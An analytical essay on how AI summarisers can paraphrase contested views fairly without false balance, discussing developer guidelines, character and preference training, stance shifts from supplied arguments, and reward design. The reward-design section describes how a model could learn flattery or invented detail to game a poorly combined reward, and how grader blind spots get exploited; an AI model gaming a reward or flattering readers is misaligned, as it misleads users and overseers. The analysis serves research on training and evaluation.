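
Dropping qualifications from a scientific claim can harm the side that made it as much as a hostile summary does. Suppose an economist reports that, in the twelve cities she studied, rents rose slightly faster where more immigrants arrived. A summary says, "She has shown that immigration drives up rents." A critic can now answer with a city where immigration rose and rents fell, although one such city is compatible with her result. The summariser may have meant to make her finding clearer, but has given the critic a straw man. If the summary instead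 adds qualifications, saying that immigration "might, in some places, possibly" affect rents, readers will think she found almost nothing.

Readers can't be relied on to infer the limits that a paraphrase leaves out. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and models interpret unquantified claims like "immigration drives up rents" differently. The model, the economist and the reader may each interpret that sentence as covering a different number of cities.

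### Stating a view and weighing it

A summariser can be charitable to a poorly supported view, such as some parents' belief that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) causes autism, and still be honest about the evidence. Charity concerns how the summary states each position, while balance concerns the space, weight and verdict it gives each one. A summary can get either right without the other.

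| | Weight fits the evidence | False balance |
|---|---|---|
| View stated fairly | Some parents think the MMR vaccine caused their child's autism, because the first signs appeared soon after the injection. Large studies have found no link. | Some parents think the MMR vaccine caused their child's autism, because the first signs appeared soon after the injection. Others think the vaccine is safe. |
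| View caricatured | Some parents think doctors are out to poison children. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. | Some parents think doctors are out to poison children. Others think the vaccine is safe. |

The summary at the top left states the parents' view as they would and makes clear that the evidence is against it. Stating the view fairly also allows a better correction. Once readers know the parents' reason is timing, the summary can explain that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine. Correcting the caricature would not be useful, because the parents never said it.

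The best objection to treating charity and balance separately is that readers don't separate them. In Koehler's experiments, people who read a comment from one expert on each side thought experts were more divided, even when they also saw the exact percentages. If a well-stated minority view has the same effect, a charitable paraphrase can mislead readers about how much expert support the view has. Stating the verdict first probably won't prevent this, since showing the percentages before the comments worked no better than showing them afterwards. The choice of verb can also affect both charity and balance. "The parents point out" endorses the claim that follows, while "the parents allege" casts doubt on it.

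A tester can check for this by asking readers what the parents believe and why, and then what share of specialists agree with them.

If readers get the first answer right and the second wrong, the summary states the view well but needs to make its weight clearer. Stating the view less accurately wouldn't help, because readers would then be wrong about the parents too.

### Harder cases

Keeping the paraphrase separate from the verdict is harder when a position consists of nothing but a false factual claim. No plausible reading of "the MMR vaccine causes autism" is true, so choosing a charitable reading can't help. Charity here means giving the parents' real reasons for believing the claim, without implying that they are stupid or malicious. Writing that some parents "have concerns about vaccine safety" is vaguer than what they believe and protects their claim from correction, since nobody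 can refute a concern. If the paraphrase states the claim and the reasons accurately, the verdict can be as blunt as the evidence allows.

A request for the "strongest case" causes a different problem, because a summariser can build a misleading case entirely from true statements. Suppose that a useless remedy has a 5% chance of seeming to work in any one trial, and researchers run 20 independent trials. The chance that at least one of them seems to show a benefit is

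1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64

A model could therefore find a real favourable trial for most of the useless remedies that researchers had tested this often. If a remedy's supporters rely on that trial, a faithful account of their view should say so, but the summary must add that the other 19 trials found no benefit. Without that addition, it may state the supporters' case fairly but still misrepresent the evidence. If the supporters have never mentioned the trial, a model that includes it in their case is also steel-manning them.

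A moral dispute may have no expert consensus to report. Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who accepts that reporters should give equal weight to the best arguments on both sides of a political or social issue, but not of a scientific one. Most real disputes involve both factual and moral questions. In the debate over assisted dying, it is partly a factual question whether safeguards protect frail patients where the practice is legal, and a summariser can report which side the evidence favours. But a summariser who gave a verdict on whether people have a right to choose their death would be taking a side. A summariser should therefore weigh the factual premises one by one and leave the moral conclusion to the reader.

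Equal weight isn't right for every moral question either. No scientific study shows that slavery is wrong, but a summary that gave its defenders half the space would be absurd. Informed people no longer dispute that slavery is wrong, so the question isn't contested. This reasoning works for slavery but helps little with views that are just starting to lose or gain respectable defenders.

The hardest case is a dispute over whether a question is still open, because the two sides disagree about how much weight each position deserves. Wikipedia's *Don't "teach the controversy"*, an essay by its editors, suggests checking the field's own sources, which will document the controversy if it is genuine. This is a sensible starting point, but the answer may differ between parts of a field and change over time. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used models to trace opinion on high-temperature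 superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at temperatures unusually high for superconductors. The explanations researchers favoured varied between families of these materials, and an early consensus gave way to several competing theories. A summary should therefore give a date and specify which question is settled.

Dissenters may reply that the field ignores them unfairly, and sometimes they are right. A summary can include this complaint: "Most specialists regard the question as settled. A few say that journals reject contrary results." The complaint is a factual claim, so the summariser can weigh the evidence for it.

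The number of texts that express doubt is a poor measure of how open a question is. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan by industry opponents of climate action, leaked in 1998, to recruit and train scientists who shared the industry's views. The planners intended to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If the campaign had succeeded, a model that used that percentage to judge how open the question was would have overstated scientific doubt.

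## Can models be trained to be charitable without false balance?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should handle disputed questions. Both companies want the models to treat views fairly and be honest about evidence, but rules alone don't produce that behaviour. Training rewards some answers over others, and rewarding fairness to people can make a model less honest about evidence, or the other way round.

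### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. On political topics, Claude should by default give balanced, accurate information and not volunteer its own opinions. It should also make the best case for most views when asked, and present several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

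The condition about consensus guards against false balance. Specialists agree that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, so Claude doesn't need to present the opposite belief as an equal alternative. But Claude has to judge whether a consensus exists, and that question is often part of the dispute.

The instruction to make the best case for a view is riskier for paraphrase, because the best case is a steel man. The best case for Joan's policy might include an exemption for refugees that she never proposed. Anthropic's 2025 guidance tied the best case to the ideological Turing test, which limits such improvements to ones that Joan's side would recognise. The matching passage in the constitution omits that test.

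Some of the constitution's honesty rules fit paraphrase better. Anthropic tells Claude not to mislead through selective emphasis, loaded framing or statements that are only technically true, which would rule out presenting a weak man. The constitution also treats deliberate vagueness as dishonest when it is meant to avoid controversy or placate people. Softening "the vaccine causes autism" to "concerns about vaccine safety" could break that rule.

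Anthropic also lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice. By the same reasoning, Claude can explain why some parents blame the vaccine without endorsing their view. Anthropic asks for more care with subjects like alternative medicine, where a reader could come to harm, and vaccines are surely one of them.

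A persuasive essay doesn't count as a lie under these rules, because the user knows it isn't Claude's own view. But a paraphrase is a sincere claim about what someone else thinks. When Claude reports that Joan would keep immigration at its current level, it is making a claim about Joan, not about immigration policy. If the report is wrong, Claude has told the user something false.

OpenAI reorganised the rules in its Model Spec around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are honesty, care, human agency and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means helping people to understand and choose for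 themselves.

These values are too general to settle how to describe an unpopular view. An earlier revision was more specific. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI encouraged answering politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. In the revision itself, OpenAI asked the model to explain the strongest arguments for each position and to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is close to Wikipedia's principle of due weight.

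In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the October version with its predecessor and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This matters for charity, which is difficult only when the kinder reading and the more accurate one differ.

A passage that OpenAI wrote about users in the new Spec would also make a good rule for paraphrase. The model may predict what a user would choose after more thought, but it shouldn't treat that prediction "as a decision the user has already made". Likewise, a model might predict that Joan would exempt refugees if somebody asked her, but it shouldn't report the exemption as her policy. However, the Spec's rules on whose intentions to follow cover OpenAI, developers and users, and Joan is none of these.

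### System prompts and character training

The simplest way to apply such rules is to put them in the system prompt. Anthropic did this with its guidance on even-handedness, but it gives no figure for the effect and warns that the method isn't foolproof. Businesses that build on Claude can also replace Anthropic's instructions with their own.

A company could also use a system prompt to slant answers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that one of the commitments accompanying the Spec is never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

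Instructions can also backfire. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its answers as an impartial reviewer helped it preserve stances a little, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that warning models against inaccuracies made most of their research summaries less accurate.

Character training changes the model itself. Anthropic has used it since early 2024, and in outline it has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a set of traits as statements in the first person, such as a commitment to explain different perspectives with nuance.
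2. A model generates messages that users might send on a relevant subject, and several possible answers to each.
3. A model ranks the answers by how well they fit the traits.
4. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what earns a reward, makes answers like the top-ranked ones more likely.

The constitution has a similar role. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses it to create training data and to rank responses. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in supervised learning, where a model imitates example texts, and in reinforcement learning.

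The published traits mostly concern the model's own neutrality. One is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal, but an answer could do that and still misreport Joan's position. Another is to present objective data without suggesting that people need to change their minds. This is reasonable when someone asks about immigration levels, but it might discourage the model from plainly correcting a false belief when a parent asks about the MMR vaccine.

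Another trait is respect for traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* criticises this for aligning Claude with current US political demands. The trait mentions both sides, but it's fair to ask who chooses the traits and whose politics they have in mind. A trait such as "I report what people said at the strength they said it" would avoid the problem because it doesn't refer to any political camp.

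Anthropic's post doesn't measure what character training adds. Later Claude models scored higher on Paired Prompts, but much else about them had changed too, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of Claude's even-handedness comes from character training. Anthropic has also compared the values that different Claude models express, and hopes this will eventually let it trace differences between models to particular training decisions. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, OpenAI's current models don't yet fully meet the revised Spec, and the company is exploring new training methods.

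### Training on people's approval

The Habermas Machine is the clearest case of training a model on people's endorsement of a text. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement through fair discussion. Its task was to write a statement on a political question that a small group of British participants could support:

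1. Each member of the group wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model, which had learned from earlier participants' ratings, predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, and the group saw the winning draft.
5. The members criticised the draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised version.

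The experiments' 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge during the process.

An analysis of the wording found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. The round of criticism probably helped, because dissenters could object to a draft that ignored them. Ordinary summaries have no such step, which may be one reason *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* later found that other models represented minority views less well.

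But the Habermas Machine wrote statements for a group to endorse, not paraphrases of each member's position. Joan and Martin could both endorse "The country needs more homes and more nurses", although it leaves out what each wants done about immigration. A reward for shared approval favours statements everyone can accept, and these may be vague. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledged that the system didn't check facts. If all five members of a group believed that the MMR vaccine caused autism, the statement they liked best would probably include that belief. Later critics have objected that the participants never argued with one another directly, which is what Habermas had in mind.

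The language model behind the system is now several generations old. The project's lasting result is that a model can learn to predict which texts particular people will endorse, accurately enough to help write them. A trainer would need a similar predictor, because people who hold a position can't read every draft a model produces in training.

### Why training can make summaries bland

Most commercial models go through preference training. People choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then raises the predicted reward. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, found that this makes summaries more neutral in tone than their sources. The training maximises the average value of

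R(x, y) − β × D<sub>KL</sub>(new model ‖ original model)

R is the reward for summary y of text x. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from those of the model before preference training. β sets the size of the penalty for this change. The penalty stops the model from producing strange writing that gets a high reward.

Krasitskii and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with three values of β, using Reddit posts and news articles in eight languages. They measured how much sentiment varied within each text and how far the summaries' sentiment differed from that of the sources.

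| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sentiment in the summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Divergence from the sources' sentiment | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Word overlap with reference summaries | 41.9 | 42.3 | 42.6 |

The spread in the source texts ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the language. With a stronger penalty, the summaries were flatter and overlapped slightly more with the references, so a developer who looked only at overlap would have chosen the flattest model.

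The researchers attribute 62% of the suppression of emotional words to the penalty, arguing that such words are often rare and that the penalty discourages rare words. This explanation is puzzling, because the penalty pulls a model back towards its earlier self. In a separate comparison, on a different scale, the earlier model's summaries had a spread of 0.210, compared with 0.121 after preference training, so a stronger penalty should have restored emotion.

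Their remedy reduces the penalty for emotional words. Each word's penalty is multiplied by

w = 1 − γ for emotional words, and w = 1 for all others

Setting γ to 0.5, which halves the penalty, raised the spread from 0.121 to 0.167, recovering about half of the loss, while the overlap score fell only from 36.8 to 36.3. This change could be useful even if the explanation is wrong. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model, also flattened the summaries, but slightly less, to a spread of 0.138.

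The study measured sentiment, which is a poor guide to stance, and many of its texts were machine translations. The remedy also lowers the penalty for all emotional words. A model could more easily report that Martin is "furious", but it could also more easily describe Joan's policy as a "barrier against newcomers". For paraphrase, the penalty should be lower only for words that report the author's feelings, which would be harder to identify automatically than emotional words in general.

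### Does taking in a case change the model's answer?

A model has to take in someone's arguments before it can set out their case. If it then leans towards that person's position, its account of the evidence could become less reliable. Charity would then cause false balance in the model's own assessment, before any reader sees the text.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested how much supplied arguments change a model's answers. They took 107 American disputes and about a thousand human-written arguments from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They had models choose between two positions when given no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture, and equal numbers for each side. They tested five models on every dispute and four more on the ten where the first five disagreed most.

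Some answers depended almost entirely on which arguments the model was given. With no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. Given only arguments for removal, it always favoured removal, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B always sided with critics of the Affordable Care Act when given only their arguments, but did so only 7% of the time when the researchers added a single argument in favour of the act.

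Most answers were more stable than these examples suggest. All nine models scored between 5 and 11 on a 0-to-100 scale of how much arguments changed their majority answer. In 39% of model-issue pairs, the model began with a firm position, giving the same answer at least 95% of the time.

Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side in 83% of its answers on gun control, but its refusals on political questions disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. A rule that keeps a model neutral when someone asks its opinion may therefore fail if they paste in an article first.

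Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested five open models on 30 political, historical and religious questions. The prompts included three to seven short arguments, all for the same side. Answers moved towards the arguments or stayed the same, and opposition to the arguments did not increase in any setting. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the supplied viewpoint on 3% of the topics without arguments and on 47% when the prompt presented the arguments in a single paragraph. Across all the tests, though, most answers that had been opposed or neutral stayed that way.

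The models' agreement might have been mere sycophancy toward a user who seemed to hold the view. To test this, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from other questions. Agreement fell, so it depended at least partly on the content of the arguments.

A shift can be reasonable, since someone who hears a good argument about school uniforms may sensibly change their mind. Both studies also required a choice between two answers, and a model may have treated the supplied arguments as the basis for its answer. Shifts are a more serious problem on settled questions. A model that reads a moving account by a parent who blames the MMR vaccine should understand the parent better but be no less sure about the science.

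Neither study asked models to paraphrase anything. A tester could ask a model how strong the evidence is in a fresh conversation, and again just after it has written up one side's case. If the second answer leaned towards that side, the summariser could write the verdict in a separate call from the paraphrase, one that includes the disputed claim but not that side's arguments. This would take little effort, but the paraphrase could still sway readers.

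### What should the reward measure?

A reward for charitable paraphrase needs at least three scores, because each one fails when used alone. Fidelity measures how closely the paraphrase matches its source, clause by clause, and whether it leaves out any arguments. Recognition measures whether people who hold the position accept the paraphrase as a statement of their view. Weight measures whether a reader gets an accurate idea of the evidence.

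Rewards for fidelity alone would encourage copying, and rewards for recognition alone would encourage flattery.

The fault in rewarding weight alone is less obvious. Suppose that 97% of specialists reject a claim, and the score is

W = 1 − |share of specialists that readers think reject it − 0.97|

If a summary never mentions the claim's supporters, readers might guess that 99% of specialists reject it, for a score of 0.98. If the summary states the supporters' view well, readers might guess 85%, for a score of 0.88. The model would then learn to leave the supporters out, even though a reader who wanted to know what they think would learn nothing from the summary.

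Combining the scores is also difficult. Suppose a mother writes that the MMR vaccine caused her son's autism, because the first signs appeared soon after his injection. The table gives invented scores for four summaries of her post.

| Summary | Fidelity | Recognition | Weight | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats her post word for word | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Adds that she has studied the research closely, then states that large studies found no link | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
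| States only that large studies found no link | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gives her belief and her reason in new words, then states that large studies found no link | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The second summary has the highest average score, because the points it gains through flattery offset those it loses by inventing her research. Ranking by the lowest of the three scores puts the honest summary first. That rule is better here because a high score for one quality can't make up for a serious failure in another.

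If training rewards the lowest of the three scores, and that score is usually recognition, training will mostly respond to noise. Recognition is probably the noisiest score because people who hold the same position disagree about accounts of it and may mark an account down if an unwelcome verdict follows. A trainer could instead set a minimum for each score and reward the average only when a summary passes all three. People who hold the position should also rate the account of their view before seeing the verdict.

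In a moral dispute, the weight score should cover only the factual premises. Scoring the moral question as though experts were evenly split would build false balance into the reward.

A grader's mistakes also matter more in training than in testing. A model that produces thousands of drafts will make kinds of error that its grader overlooks, and the reward will then encourage them. A different grader and people who hold the positions should therefore judge the final model. P³SUM's automatic test did not use a different grader.

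### Would the training carry over to new disputes?

No training set can include every dispute, and new ones keep appearing. Anthropic thinks a model is more likely to develop good values if it is taught the reasons behind rules than if it is taught the rules alone. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at the company published evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people facing dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on one of these tests to about zero, although the model's situation in the test was very different from those in the training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test, but not the results of separate audits.

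This suggests that thousands of corrected paraphrases about immigration might teach a model to paraphrase well on immigration and little else. It might learn more from examples that explain why a summary shouldn't turn Joan's hint into a promise, or why the mother's reason deserves a fair statement even though her conclusion is false. But the experiments measured whether models behaved well, and accurate paraphrase also takes skill, so a model disposed to preserve a moderate stance may still overstate it.

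Researchers have tested several parts of this problem separately: approval as a training signal, a remedy for flattened tone, the effect of reading one side's arguments, and training on reasons. None of these studies trained a model to paraphrase contested positions with rewards for fidelity, recognition and weight together, so it is still unknown whether such training would produce charity without false balance.

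Researchers could test this directly by training separate copies of one model on each score alone, on all three scores, and on all three with explanations, and leaving another copy untrained. Each copy would then paraphrase both sides of disputes absent from the training data, including some with strong evidence on one side. People who hold each position would judge the paraphrases, and other readers would use them to say what each side believes and how strong its evidence is. If the combined reward worked, readers of paraphrases from a copy trained on it would answer both questions more accurately than readers of the untrained copy's paraphrases.
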